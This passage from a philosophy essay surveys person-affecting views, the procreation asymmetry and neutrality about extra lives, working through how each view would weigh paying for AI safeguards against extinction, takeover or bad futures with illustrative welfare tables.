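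A narrow view accepts the conclusion. It compares each person only with themselves and ignores gains from replacing some future people with better-off ones, so on this view the government may choose either option. Thornley's survey of the field lists several defenders of narrow views, including Andreas Mogensen and Joe Horton. They can fairly ask whom the government has wronged, since Dev is glad to be alive and nobody else has a complaint. This argument is less convincing if Dev's welfare is 1 instead of 50, because the narrow view still permits either option.

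A wide view counts these gains. It first matches each person with themselves across the two outcomes, then matches the remaining people in one outcome with those in the other. Cara and Dev become counterparts, so choosing Dev's future counts as a loss of 40. Meacham claims in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations* that such a theory solves the non-identity problem and avoids Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion about lives barely worth living. But the wide view fits poorly with the guiding thought, because it requires the government to choose Cara's future even though that is better for nobody.

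In *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley raises a further objection to wide views with a case called Two-Shot Non-Identity, which splits one choice into two. Suppose a couple must have either a child at welfare level 50 or a different child at level 90. A wide view tells them to have the happier child. Now suppose they have the child at 50 first and only later decide whether to have the other. They were allowed to have the first child, and nobody has to have a second, so they can stop there and reach an outcome that the wide view forbids in a single choice. A defender could say that having the first child obliges them to have the second, but that is a strange obligation. Without it, whether the same outcome is permissible depends on how many choices led to it.

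For AI, how much of the long-run future a person-affecting view counts depends largely on whether the view is narrow or wide. The table compares three outcomes with a good future in which 10¹⁶ contingent people live at welfare 90. It leaves out effects on people who exist either way.

| What happens instead | Loss on a narrow view | Loss on a wide view |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ different people live at 50 under a bad lock-in | None | 40 for each of 10¹⁶ people |
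| Ten billion different people live at 50 after an AI takeover | None | 40 for each of ten billion people |
| Nobody lives, because AI kills everyone | None | None |

A wide view therefore supports improving a future that will contain many people in any case, which is one large part of the longtermist programme. It doesn't count the lost generations as a reason to prevent extinction, because an empty future has nobody to match with the people who would have lived. In the takeover row it counts only ten billion losses, since everyone else in the good future remains unmatched. Real policies change the odds of all these outcomes, and philosophers disagree about how person-affecting views should deal with risk.

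### Neutrality about extra lives

Critics of longtermism often rely on neutrality, the simpler claim that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse. The philosopher Kieran Setiya used it to argue that small risks of extinction need not outweigh our other concerns. In *Neutrality about creating good lives*, a talk on the theme of her later chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, Steele (2022) replies that neutrality does not restore common-sense priorities.

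Suppose two people have welfare 2 and 3, and we could add a third person at either 4 or 5. Adding that person at 5 is better than adding them at 4, so the two additions can't both be exactly as good as adding nobody, since they would then be equally good. Neutrality about adding people must therefore mean that the larger and smaller populations are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

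Now compare four populations:

| Population | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3 | 4 | Never exists |
| E | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| F | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| G | 3 | 3 | Never exists |

By neutrality, E is no worse than D. F seems better than E, because it has more total welfare and shares it equally. So F can't be worse than D, even though the second person is worse off in F and the only other change is that a third person exists. Extra lives can also cancel gains. The second person has more in E than in G, but E can't be better than G, because F is better than E and no better than G.

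The philosopher John Broome calls neutrality "greedy" for this reason. He thought that climate change would probably alter the size of the population a great deal, and that neutrality would then imply that climate change was probably not bad. Neutrality might imply the same about an AI policy that changes how many people are born.

Steele finds neutrality's effect on gains more disturbing than its effect on losses. World peace followed by many happy generations is far better than human extinction for people alive now, and their descendants would have excellent lives. Yet under neutrality, those extra lives can make the two outcomes incommensurable. *Puzzles for everyone*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly objects that neutrality can't rank a utopia above a barren rock. Steele concludes that people who dislike longtermism should focus on its empirical assumptions, though she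 leaves open that some version of neutrality may be defensible.

This seems right about neutrality as a way of ranking whole outcomes. A necessitarian can avoid the problem by ignoring contingent people. In a choice between D and F, only the first two people are necessary, so D wins by 7 to 6. If the options are only E and F, the third person is necessary too, and F wins by 9 to 8. But if D is also available, the third person stops counting, and E beats F by 7 to 6. It is hard to believe that adding an option nobody takes should reverse the order of the other two.

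### When one person becomes two

Thornley's fission argument starts from a thought experiment of Parfit's. Surgeons could divide Anna's brain and put each half into an exact replica of her body. The two people, Lefty and Righty, would both have her memories and character, and her stream of consciousness would continue into each of them. Anna's life has a welfare of 80 if she doesn't have the operation. If she does, she has 70 before the split, and Lefty and Righty each have 100 afterwards.

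A person-affecting view must specify whether Lefty and Righty are contingent people, whose good lives give us no reason to operate. If they are, a hard view forbids the operation, because Anna's own figure falls from 80 to 70. But the operation looks good for Anna. If only Lefty woke up, Anna would have survived into a wonderful life, and it is hard to see how Righty waking up next door could make that worse for her. The view would therefore forbid an operation that is better for the one existing person and very good for everyone else, which is against the spirit of person-affecting ethics. The view also can't count only Lefty, because Lefty and Righty don't differ in any relevant way.

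Perhaps each should count for half. Thornley tests this with two different splits:

- In Split B, Anna has 10 before the operation, then Lefty has 90 and Righty 10.
- In Split C, Anna again has 10, then Lefty and Righty each have 60.

Split B seems better for Anna than an undivided life with a welfare of 80, since her share and Lefty's already total 100. Split C seems better still, since it has more welfare, spread more evenly. But if Lefty's and Righty's welfare counts for half, Split C scores only 10 + 30 + 30 = 70, which is less than 80, so a hard view forbids it.

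The remaining option is to count both in full, but then the extreme demands return. If we could split everyone into enough people with lives barely worth living, we would have to do so under any version of the view that adds up welfare and requires us to do what is best. Or suppose humans reproduced by splitting every 70 years, so everybody in the far future was a continuation of somebody alive now. We would have to give up nearly everything good in our present lives for a tiny chance of that long future. Thornley concludes that person-affecting views have little advantage over the total view, and that the trouble comes from features both can share, such as adding up welfare and taking long-shot bets.

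A defender can reply that these cases are relevantly different from ordinary ones because Anna's successors continue her life. A sacrifice for them is therefore closer to saving for retirement than to giving everything up for strangers. Thornley answers that the sacrifice is implausible, whoever benefits, because it is so large and the chance of success is so small, but admits to having no further argument on that point. The defender's reply is good, and the guiding thought still stands. But Thornley does show that people who reject longtermism mainly because they dislike gambling on tiny probabilities need a different theory of risk, and that restricting whose welfare counts will not give them one.

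### Weak complaints from very many people

Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, also a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, avoids the question of who counts by assuming that future people can make the same complaints as we can. It also holds population size fixed and sets the non-identity problem aside. Curran argues that longtermism still does badly under these assumptions, because no future person has a strong claim to the kind of help it recommends.

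Her argument uses contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is right if it follows a principle nobody could reasonably reject. People can object only on their own behalf, and we must compare their objections one at a time, so a hundred headaches never outweigh one death.

In Curran's example, 100 million people each have a 0.005% risk of developing a fatal disease, and Arthur already has it. We can either give everyone a pill that removes the risk or give Arthur a treatment that will almost certainly cure him. The pill saves 5,000 lives in expectation. But if we compare people's complaints by looking at each person's prospects before anyone else falls ill, we should treat Arthur, because he faces near-certain death and each of the others faces only a 0.005% risk of death.

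Some contractualists look instead at the people who will turn out to be harmed, even if we can't yet name them. If the risks are independent, about 5,000 people will die without the pill, and their complaints are as serious as Arthur's. This approach does not help with AI risk, because the system either goes rogue and kills everyone or it doesn't. If the disease worked like that, we could not predict that 5,000 people would die without the pill. Each of the 100 million people would have a complaint about a possible death, discounted by 99.995%, and Arthur's complaint would again outweigh each of theirs.

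The obvious objection is that this reasoning also applies to cases where its conclusion seems wrong. Suppose a volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing a city of ten million people, and protecting the city would use up the money needed to save one patient, Donald. The reasoning seems to favour saving Donald, though most of us think a government should protect the city. Curran replies that a government which protects many places against many disasters can be nearly certain of saving somebody eventually. She admits two problems with this reply. A useless project could be justified by including it in a successful programme, and a programme with only a 70% chance of saving anyone still seems worth having. She also replies that we know how to protect people from volcanoes, so the longer we wait, the more likely it is that the protection will save lives. With the far future, we doubt that our efforts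 will work at all, and waiting does not remove that doubt.

Whether this excludes AI safety depends on the probabilities. Curran's argument is strongest against work that makes only a tiny difference to the odds. If a policy could cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from 20% to 5%, each person's complaint would be discounted by 85%. It would still be weaker than Arthur's, but no longer negligible. Some philosophers allow complaints to be added together if each is close enough in seriousness to the competing complaint, and on such a theory the complaints of a large enough group might outweigh Arthur's.

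The argument also applies to people alive today. A measure that reduces the chance of extinction by one in a million gives each of them only a one-in-a-million chance of being saved, so their individual claims are far weaker than Arthur's. Anyone who uses Curran's reasoning to dismiss longtermist AI work must therefore also give up the person-affecting case for that work, unless the work substantially reduces the risk.

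## The procreation asymmetry and attempts to justify it

Someone who gives no weight to contingent people has no reason, for the child's own sake, to avoid creating a child who will live in agony. Hardly anyone can accept this. Most people who doubt that we should create extra happy people therefore hold the procreation asymmetry, which has two halves:

- If a person would certainly have a bad life, we ought not to create that person.
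- If a person would certainly have a good life, we may create that person, but we don't have to.

Both halves leave aside effects on everyone else. Narveson argued for the pair in 1967, and McMahan named it in 1981.

Suppose a couple learn that any child they conceive will have a disease that causes constant pain and an early death, and that no treatment would make the child's life worth living. Most people think the child's suffering would make it wrong to conceive. Another couple could have a healthy child who would very probably be happy, but they would rather not be parents. Most people think this is up to them, and would find it odd to urge them to conceive for the child's sake.

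People reason in the same way about public policy. *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'* (Frick 2014) quotes the philosopher John Broome, who observes that safer roads save some lives and also lead to the births of all the descendants those people go on to have. The descendants' welfare is usually far greater than that of the people saved, yet we routinely ignore it when we decide what safety is worth. Broome argued against the intuition behind this omission for almost fifteen years, and admitted that he still felt it.

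### Why happiness seems to count in one way and not another

If the suffering a child would experience is a reason not to conceive them, it is hard to see why the happiness a child would experience isn't a reason to conceive them. McMahan (2009), in *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*, presents this problem as an argument from symmetry. A miserable life is bad for the person who lives it, even if never existing would not have been better for them. We have a reason not to do what is bad for someone in this way, so we have a reason not to create a miserable child. A happy life is good for the person who lives it in the same way, so by the same reasoning we have a reason to create a happy child.

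The asymmetry can't be justified by saying that the happiness of possible people counts for nothing. Suppose a child's life would contain 90 units of good and 20 of bad. If the 90 counted for nothing, the 20 would still be a reason against having the child, and only other people's interests could justify having it. Every life contains some suffering, so there would be a case against every birth. David Benatar accepts a conclusion like this in *Better Never to Have Been*, but few others do.

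For the asymmetry to hold, the 90 units of happiness must therefore cancel the 20, making it permissible to have the child, but the remaining 70 must give the parents no reason to do so. McMahan calls these the cancelling and reason-giving functions of good things. Happiness has both functions within the life of someone who already exists, and he could find no explanation of why it should have only the cancelling function when we create people.

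An obvious justification, that harming people is worse than failing to benefit them, supports only what McMahan calls the Weak Asymmetry, on which we have a reason to create happy people but a stronger reason not to create miserable ones. This is because most of us think we have some reason to benefit people, even if it is weaker than our reason not to harm them. Frick adds that creating a miserable person seems about as bad as making an existing person equally miserable, whereas creating a happy person seems to matter far less than making an existing person happy. A general difference between harms and benefits can't explain why benefits seem to matter less when they involve creating someone, while harms do not.

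### Complaints that nobody can make

Perhaps morality is about avoiding reasonable complaints. A child born into agony can complain about being created, but a happy child who is never conceived can't complain. Had that child been born, it might have been grateful, but on this account we have no moral reason to earn gratitude. The account also handles the cancelling problem, because someone whose life contains 90 units of good and 20 of unavoidable bad can hardly complain about having been born.

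The basis of the miserable child's complaint is less clear. People usually complain that they are worse off than they could have been, but McMahan denies that this child is worse off than if it had never existed. The defender must say that a life can be bad enough in itself to give the person living it a complaint, without any comparison. That seems right. But the account works only if avoiding complaints is all that matters morally here, and anyone who thinks happy lives are worth creating will reject that assumption.

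Aaron (2023), in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*, objects that appealing to complaints gives the wrong answer when we must choose between creating different people. If we create someone who will live thirty happy years instead of someone else who would have lived seventy, the person we create has nothing to complain about. Aaron proposes that we have reasons to prevent what is bad for people but no reasons to promote what is good for them, and counts unfulfilled potential as bad. A life of thirty years falls further short of what a human life can be, so we should create the person who would live seventy.

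To explain why helping existing people matters, Aaron says that it reduces the potential they leave unfulfilled. But every life contains some pain and some unfulfilled potential. If these bad things counted and the good things in a life could not offset them, we would again have a reason against having any child, so the theory still has to let good things offset bad ones.

### Happiness as a promise to keep

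*Against Conditional Beneficence*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that criticises Frick's account, says many people regard the account as the best existing defence of the asymmetry. Frick compares having a child to making a promise. If you know you will be away tomorrow, you have a reason not to promise to walk your neighbour's dog, but being able to keep the promise would not give you a reason to make it. Similarly, lacking a working oxygen mask is a reason not to climb Everest, but having one is not a reason to climb it.

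In each case a standard applies only if you do a certain thing, and you have reason to avoid failing it but no reason to seek out chances to meet it. For procreation, Frick holds, in effect, the following principle:

We have a moral reason to (if we create someone, give them a life worth living).

The brackets show that the reason applies to the whole conditional. A couple can comply by having no child or by having a child with a good life. If they can't give any child a good life, they can comply only by having none, which is one half of the asymmetry. If they already have a child, they can comply only by making its life good. If both options are open, the principle doesn't favour having the child, which is the other half. If the reason arose only once they had created someone, it would come too late to count against conceiving a child whom nobody could help.

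Frick admits that the idea of a standard is already asymmetrical, so relying on it alone would assume what he wants to prove. His independent argument is that people's welfare matters because people matter. The total view, as he understands it, reverses this and holds that people matter because they add welfare to the world. Someone matters, he argues, because of characteristics they have, for example that things can go well or badly for them. A person who never exists has no characteristics. So if a couple don't have a happy child, there is nobody whose missing happiness should concern us.

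The same approach lets Frick say that parents who will have a child in any case should choose the happier of two possible children, so his account avoids the usual difficulty with non-identity. *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry* (Bykvist and Campbell, 2025) criticises the account but calls it more plausible than earlier ones.

Aaron (2022) rejects both the comparisons and the independent argument. He thinks we can accept that we should help people for their own sake without concluding that we have no reason to create them. *Against Conditional Beneficence* makes the related criticism that Frick conflates two ideas of what it is for a reason to concern states of affairs. It seems possible to care about people for their own sake and also think it good for there to be more of them.

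The comparison with promises is also limited, because keeping a promise mainly avoids wronging someone, whereas a happy life is a positive good for the person who has it. Frick points out that justice, freedom and equality resemble promises, since nobody thinks we should create more people just so that they can treat each other justly. But a sceptic can reply that these values are also largely about not wronging people. Frick has shown that this pattern is coherent and common, but not that happiness must follow it.

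### Losses in worlds where the person exists

Melinda Roberts thinks that existing can be better for a person than never existing, and that possible people matter just as much as actual ones. In her view, a person has a loss in an outcome if some other available outcome would have been better for them, but the loss can count against an outcome only if the person exists in it.

The table shows how this works for a child whose welfare would be either −10 or +10, with non-existence counted as zero to keep the arithmetic simple.

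| Child | If the parents have the child | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Miserable (−10) | Loses 10, which counts | No loss |
| Happy (+10) | No loss | Loses 10, which doesn't count |

Having the miserable child therefore makes things worse, but not having the happy child does not. Frick objects that Roberts could equally well have counted gains in outcomes where the person exists, which would give parents a reason to have the happy child. Roberts considered this alternative in 2011 and said that it would fail to capture the asymmetry, which is true but won't persuade anyone who doubts the asymmetry.

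Roberts (2025) gives a better answer in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* The losses of people who exist and suffer look different from the losses of people who never exist. Ordinary thinking about parenthood reflects this, since we think our parents had to do well by us once they had us but had no duty to have us. Roberts also argues that McMahan's argument from symmetry has a gap. Even if both children matter and have something at stake, it doesn't follow that everything they could lose counts equally, and McMahan would need to show that it does. This is a fair defence of the asymmetry against one argument, but it doesn't explain why the losses of people who never exist shouldn't count.

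### Reasons that permit without requiring

Some reasons make an act permissible without making it a duty. The danger to your own life permits you not to enter a burning building to rescue someone, but you do nothing wrong if you go in. Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* applies this distinction to new lives. On this view, the suffering in a possible life gives us a reason that can require us not to create it, while the happiness gives us a reason that can permit us to create it but can't require us to.

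If a child's life would contain 90 units of good and 20 of bad, the happiness is enough to permit creating the child, which the suffering would otherwise forbid. If the numbers were reversed, it would not be enough. McMahan found this pattern puzzling, but it looks less strange once we see that other reasons can also permit an act without requiring it. For example, the danger of a fire permits you to stay outside. But it does so because you are the one who would be harmed, and it is not obvious what similar explanation applies to a child's happiness. Pummer's distinction makes the asymmetry easier to state consistently, but it remains unclear why happiness should only permit creating a child and not require it.

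### Could there be a weak reason to create happy people?

McMahan has moved towards accepting that we have a moral reason to create people with good lives. In *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, McMahan (2012) argues that creating someone with a good life benefits them, and that we have a moral reason to give such benefits. In *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, McMahan (2024) argues that this reason is weaker than the reason not to create someone whose life would be as bad as the other person's would be good.

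In the 2024 article, McMahan replies to Christopher Belshaw, who supports the reason against creating miserable people with an argument about newborns. If a baby's life will be so terrible that we should end it as soon as it begins, we should not start it. By the same reasoning, if we should save a baby whose life will be good, it seems that we also have a reason to start that life. Belshaw answers that death is bad only for those who want to go on living, which a newborn can't yet want. McMahan responds with the example of a baby who may live to be thirty. If you could make its life at thirty much better without making anyone worse off, you would have a reason to do so even though the baby has no wishes about being thirty, so future happiness can give us reasons before anyone wants it.

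Defenders of the asymmetry can argue that accepting reasons to create happy people has implausible implications. If such reasons were as strong as reasons to help existing people, creating a person would usually matter more than saving one, because a whole life contains more good than the remainder of a life. Weaker reasons would lessen this problem, but McMahan conceded in 2009 that some number of new happy people would still outweigh saving one existing person's life, which he found very difficult to believe.

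This concession matters because the future could contain so many people. Suppose the reason to create a happy person were only a thousandth as strong as the reason to give an existing person an equally good life. With 10¹⁶ possible people, those reasons would together be as strong as the reasons to give ten trillion existing people such lives. Someone who adds up reasons like this can't avoid longtermist conclusions by heavily discounting possible people. They need to deny that there is any reason to create happy people, or stop adding up reasons in this way.

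### Broome's objection to neutrality

The claim that creating a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse leads to a contradiction. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child at welfare level 5, or the same child at level 10, with no effect on anyone else. Neutrality implies that having the child at either level is just as good as having no child. The two levels must then be equally good, but level 10 is clearly better because the same child has twice the welfare.

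Treating the outcomes with and without the child as incommensurable removes the contradiction, because incommensurability doesn't carry over from step to step as equality does. But neutrality then becomes "greedy", as Broome objected, and can cancel real losses. The replies to him are easiest to follow with three outcomes:

| Outcome | Existing person | Extra person |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 5 | Never exists |
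| Unequal | 5 | 1 |
| Equal | 4 | 4 |

Equal is better than Unequal, and neutrality implies that Unequal is not worse than Alone. So Equal can't be worse than Alone, even though the existing person has one unit less in Equal.

Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, traces the objection to the assumption that a bad change and a neutral change must add up to a bad one. Several philosophers, including Wlodek Rabinowicz and Jacob Nebel, reject this assumption, and everyday choices give them some support. If neither a week by the sea nor a week in the mountains is better, making the seaside hotel slightly worse need not make the mountains the better choice. Broome can reply that people liked neutrality because it seemed to let them ignore effects on population, as they do when assessing road safety, and that they can't ignore those effects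 if extra lives can cancel losses.

Frick suggested in 2022 that how two outcomes compare can depend on which other outcomes are possible. If Alone and Equal are the only options, Alone is better. If all three are available, Unequal is worse than Alone, because choosing it would be unjust to the extra person, who could have had 4. Either way, the argument no longer shows that the loss has been cancelled. Mogensen doubts this, since the outcomes could come about naturally, and if nobody chose them, nobody acted unjustly. It would be strange if Equal were worse than Alone when someone chose it but not when it simply happened.

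Roberts restricts neutrality in a similar way. In her view, adding a happy person is neutral only if no available outcome would be better for that person. Having the child at 5 is therefore neutral if the only alternative is having no child, but it makes things worse if the child could have had 10. This removes the cycle. As with necessitarianism, adding an option can change how two others compare, but this seems easier to accept here because the extra option gives the child a loss that it would not otherwise have had.

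The cycle is also a problem only for people who turn the asymmetry into a ranking of outcomes. The asymmetry is consistent as a claim about what we ought to do. The couple may have no child or have the child at 10, but if they have the child, they must not leave it at 5. These permissions are enough for most decisions about parenthood. They are less helpful to a government comparing policies that would affect many generations, because it has to weigh gains and losses against each other.

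### Holding one view without the other

Neither the asymmetry nor person-affecting ethics implies the other, though people often treat the first as part of the second. If an act can be wrong only when it is worse for someone, and existing can't be better or worse for anyone than never existing, then creating a miserable child isn't wrong for the child's sake. McMahan calls this the Individual-Affecting Symmetry view. It is person-affecting, but it accepts only the half of the asymmetry about happy lives. Necessitarianism has the same result, because the miserable child is a contingent person.

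Conversely, someone can accept both halves of the asymmetry without thinking that a person's welfare matters less when their existence depends on our choice. They might believe that misery is bad wherever it occurs, and that the happiness in a new life can cancel misery but never counts in favour of creating that life. McMahan thinks that any reason not to create a miserable child must be impersonal like this, since nobody is better off if the couple don't conceive.

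| View | Is the child's misery a reason not to create it? | Is the child's happiness a reason to create it? |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | Yes | Yes, equally strong |
| Weak Asymmetry | Yes | Yes, but weaker |
| Procreation asymmetry | Yes | No |
| Necessitarianism | No | No |

If a company could create billions of digital minds that suffer, a strict necessitarian could object only to the effects on people who would exist anyway. A defender of the asymmetry could also object for the sake of the minds themselves.

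## What the asymmetry implies for extinction and for bad futures

Suppose we could choose, without making anyone now alive worse off, between a future in which 10²⁰ people live after us and flourish and one in which nobody does. Someone who accepts the procreation asymmetry may choose either, because on that view we may create good lives but don't have to. Thomas opens his working paper on the asymmetry with this choice. On the total view, replacing a one-in-a-billion chance of the empty future with the same chance of the full one adds 10¹¹ good lives in expectation. That gain would justify destroying ten times the total welfare of the eight billion people now alive.

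The asymmetry concerns only the welfare of the new people, so a person who accepts it can still have other reasons to prefer the full future. Perhaps humanity's continuation matters apart from its effect on anyone's welfare. Thomas allows that we might then have a duty to choose the full future, but not if this required sacrifices anywhere near as large as those the total view would justify.

The asymmetry covers only cases in which the new people would certainly all have good lives or certainly all have bad ones. Real decisions about AI are harder because any long future will include some bad lives, most policies make present people worse off in some way, and nobody knows which future a policy will bring about. Making these decisions requires a fuller theory in addition to the asymmetry.

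### Mixed and costly additions

In a 2019 talk, Thomas uses a man called Adam to stand for the present generation. Eve, Cain and Abel are possible future people.

In the case he calls mixed addition, Adam has a welfare of 10 whatever we do. We can either create nobody else or create Eve and Cain at 10 and Abel at −1. If all that matters is avoiding complaints, we should create nobody, because Abel is the only person who could complain. The same reasoning would imply that we should let humanity die out, because some future people will be in Abel's position.

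Thomas thinks we may create the three. He borrows the philosopher Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require an act and reasons that merely justify it, which is much like the one Pummer applies to new lives. Eve's and Cain's happiness can't require us to create the group, but it can justify doing so despite Abel's misery. On this view, we may create additional people if their lives would be good on average, but we don't have to, and we ought not to create them if their lives would be bad on average.

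In costly addition, all three new people would have good lives, but creating them reduces Adam's welfare from 10 to 9. On the hard verdict, we ought not to create them, because good new lives can't justify a loss to someone who exists either way. On the soft verdict, we may create them or not. For humanity as a whole, the hard verdict means that continuing the species would be wrong if it made the present generation even slightly worse off on balance.

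The hard verdict has some intuitive support. If you could either feed a starving child or create a happy one, you should feed the starving child. But Thomas suspects that this judgement may depend on other things, such as your power over a child starving in front of you. He also finds it puzzling that Eve's and Cain's happiness could justify creating Abel's bad life but not imposing a loss on Adam. Defenders of the hard verdict have no obvious answer to this. In the 2022 version of the paper, published in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, Thomas offers new arguments that creating good lives can justify doing harm, though it can't require it.

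### Three principles for risky choices

One simple way to handle risk is to minimise expected harm. Suppose we could create Eve, and her welfare would depend on a coin toss. If the coin lands heads or tails, her welfare will be 100, but if it lands on its edge, she will have a slightly bad life at −1. This rule forbids creating her, because doing so carries a tiny expected harm that we could avoid by not creating her. It would also forbid having any child, since any child might have a bad life. Thomas thinks a more plausible rule permits us to create people whose lives would be good in expectation.

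He reaches his own theory through three principles about when two choices deserve the same verdict. Each principle refers to a person's pair of results, meaning what they would get under each of the two options. Never existing counts as a possible result.

- Personwise supervenience: if each person has the same chance of each pair of results in both choices, the choices deserve the same verdict. It doesn't matter whether Adam and Eve are lucky on the same toss of the coin or on different ones.
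- Statewise supervenience: if the same number of people get each pair of results in both choices, however the uncertainty turns out, the choices deserve the same verdict. It doesn't matter which people they are.
- Scale invariance: adding the same number of clones of everyone, with exactly the same interests, makes no difference to the verdict.

The principles connect mixed populations with risks to a single child. Suppose we could create Ann, Bea and Cat, and three outcomes are equally likely:

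| Outcome | Ann | Bea | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | −1 |
| 2 | 10 | −1 | 10 |
| 3 | −1 | 10 | 10 |

Every outcome has two people at 10 and one at −1, so by statewise supervenience we should treat this choice like mixed addition. Each woman has a two-in-three chance of 10 and a one-in-three chance of −1. By personwise supervenience, we can correlate their outcomes so that all three get 10 or all three get −1. They are then clones, and by scale invariance we can replace them with one person who has the same chances. We should therefore judge mixed addition as we would judge creating one person whose life will probably be good but may be slightly bad.

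By the same steps, a population in which one life in a million is slightly bad corresponds to a child with a one-in-a-million chance of such a life. Almost everyone thinks it is permissible to have this child. Anyone who thinks so and accepts the three principles should also think it is permissible to create the population.

Someone who cares about equality can object that a small risk shared by everyone is fairer than certain misery for a few. The objection is stronger when we know in advance who will suffer. A society that depends on the labour of miserable digital minds does not seem acceptable just because its other members are happy enough to raise the average. Thomas sets concerns about equality aside, so his argument will not persuade people who consider them central.

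Thomas proves that, given the three principles, a theory's verdicts in risk-free choices determine its verdicts in risky ones. If we maximise total welfare when there is no risk, we should maximise expected total welfare when there is. More surprisingly, if we maximise average welfare when there is no risk, then under risk we should maximise expected total welfare divided by the expected number of people, rather than expected average welfare. With an even chance of one person at welfare 10 or nine people at welfare 0, the expected average is 5, but the ratio is 1.

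### The wide, hard view step by step

In the talk, Thomas concentrates on a wide, hard view, which he thinks is probably the most popular kind. It is wide because it counts it as a gain when happier people exist in place of less happy ones, and hard because it forbids costly addition. To compare two options, take the one with more people, or either if the numbers are equal, and add up three things:

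1. The effect on necessary people. Subtract their total welfare in the smaller option from their total welfare in the larger one.
2. The effect on equal numbers of contingent people. Take as many contingent people from the larger option as the smaller one has, assume they have the average welfare of all the contingent people in the larger option, and subtract the total for those in the smaller option.
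3. The welfare of the surplus people in the larger option. If their lives would be bad on average, add their total, which is negative. If their lives would be good, add nothing.

We ought to choose the larger option if the sum is positive and the smaller one if it is negative. If the sum is zero, we may choose either. The surplus people are a statistical remainder, and no particular person is one of them.

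In mixed addition, Adam fares the same either way, and the smaller option has no contingent people, so all three new people are surplus. Their total of 19 is positive, so it adds nothing and we may choose either option. In costly addition, Adam's loss gives −1 and the new people again add nothing, so we should not create them. Now suppose one policy leads to three new people at 6 and another to two different people at 4. Comparing two of the three with the other two gives a gain of 4, and the third adds nothing, so we ought to choose the policy with three.

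Under risk, the method is the same but uses expected numbers and expected totals. The average welfare of contingent people is their expected total welfare divided by their expected number.

The wide view has an awkward result when chance decides who exists. Suppose we can commit to one of two plans before tossing a coin. The poor plan creates Eve at welfare level 1 on heads and nobody on tails. The rich plan creates nobody on heads and Eve at level 10 on tails. Each plan creates half a person in expectation, so the rich plan is better by half of 9, or 4.5, and the view requires us to choose it. But if we knew the coin would land heads, we could permissibly choose the poor plan, since creating a good life is optional. If we knew it would land tails, we could also choose the poor plan and create nobody. Thomas finds it hard to explain why not knowing how the coin will land should make the poor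 plan wrong.

### Paying for a safer AI transition

The following figures are invented. A safeguard on AI would lower the welfare of each of the eight billion people now alive by one unit, or eight billion units in total. The danger it prevents would arrive only after all of them had died, so it does not threaten their own survival. If things go well, one trillion people will live later, each with 50 units of welfare.

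Suppose first that without the safeguard there is a 1% chance that AI leaves the Earth empty. Removing that risk adds ten billion later people in expectation. On the wide, hard view, the present generation's loss from the safeguard counts as −8 billion. Later people have an average lifetime welfare of 50 with or without the safeguard, so equal numbers of them are equally well off in the two outcomes. The surplus ten billion people have good lives, which add nothing on this view, so the present generation ought not to adopt the safeguard.

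Now suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that a regime uses AI to keep itself in power, and that a trillion different people live under it at −10. The present generation's loss is still 8 billion. But in expectation the safeguard replaces ten billion people at −10 with ten billion people at 50, a gain of 600 billion. There are no surplus people, and the present generation ought to accept its loss.

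The table shows the net case for paying under each of five views, in billions of units. It also includes a drab future in which there are a trillion different people whose lives are each worth 5 units. Present people ought to pay if the number is positive, ought not to if it is negative, and may do either if it is zero.

| View | Risk of an empty future | Risk of a miserable future | Risk of a drab future |
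|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | +492 | +592 | +442 |
| Wide, hard | −8 | +592 | +442 |
| Wide, soft | 0 | +592 | +442 |
| Narrow, hard | −8 | +92 | −8 |
| Narrow, soft | 0 | +92 | 0 |

On the narrow views, the safeguard's only benefit is that it averts 100 billion units of misery in the miserable future. On the soft views, the good lives can also offset the loss to present people, but they can never make a permissible act obligatory.

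Thomas ends his working paper with a similar choice among keeping the status quo, paying to remove a risk of extinction, and paying to turn a possible drab future into a great one. All four of his views rule out the status quo. The narrow views do so because his drab future contains some bad lives, whose expected misery exceeds the loss to present people. If a tenth of the people in the drab future above lived at −20 and the average stayed at 5, the safeguard would avert 20 billion units of misery, and the narrow views would also require paying for it.

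One version of the narrow, hard view would still reject the safeguard. On this version, the happiness of some people in the drab future cancels out the misery of others there, so only the burden on present people remains. Thomas tentatively rejects this version because of a case where we can create either Eve at 5 and Cain at −1, or Abel alone at 5. It seems wrong to create Eve and Cain when we could instead create Abel, whose life is as good as Eve's, and avoid Cain's misery.

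The wide, hard view's verdict on extinction is less stable than the table suggests. Suppose there is a 1% risk of an empty future and a separate 2% risk of the miserable one, and the safeguard only replaces the risk of an empty future with a good future. If the policy also changes who exists in every later generation, all the later people are contingent, and adding more chances of a good life slightly raises their average welfare. By Thomas's formula, this gain is worth 12 billion, which exceeds the cost, so present people ought to pay it. With far more than a trillion later people, the gain would be far larger. Thomas avoids this complication by assuming that a policy changes who exists later only where it changes how the future goes. Without that assumption, averting extinction counts in favour of a policy if the people it adds would be better off than average, and against it if they would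 be worse off. Good future lives then add something to the case for survival, but for the strange reason that they raise the average.

### When there are more than two options

Governments usually have several options, and straight comparisons can then go round in a circle:

| Option | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 | Never exists | Never exists |
| Even | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| Uneven | 95 | 125 | 125 |

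On the wide, hard view, we ought to choose Even over Small, because Adam gains 5. We ought to choose Uneven over Even, because Eve and Cain together gain 40 and Adam loses 10. And we ought to choose Small over Uneven, because Adam gains 5 and nobody has a duty to create the others.

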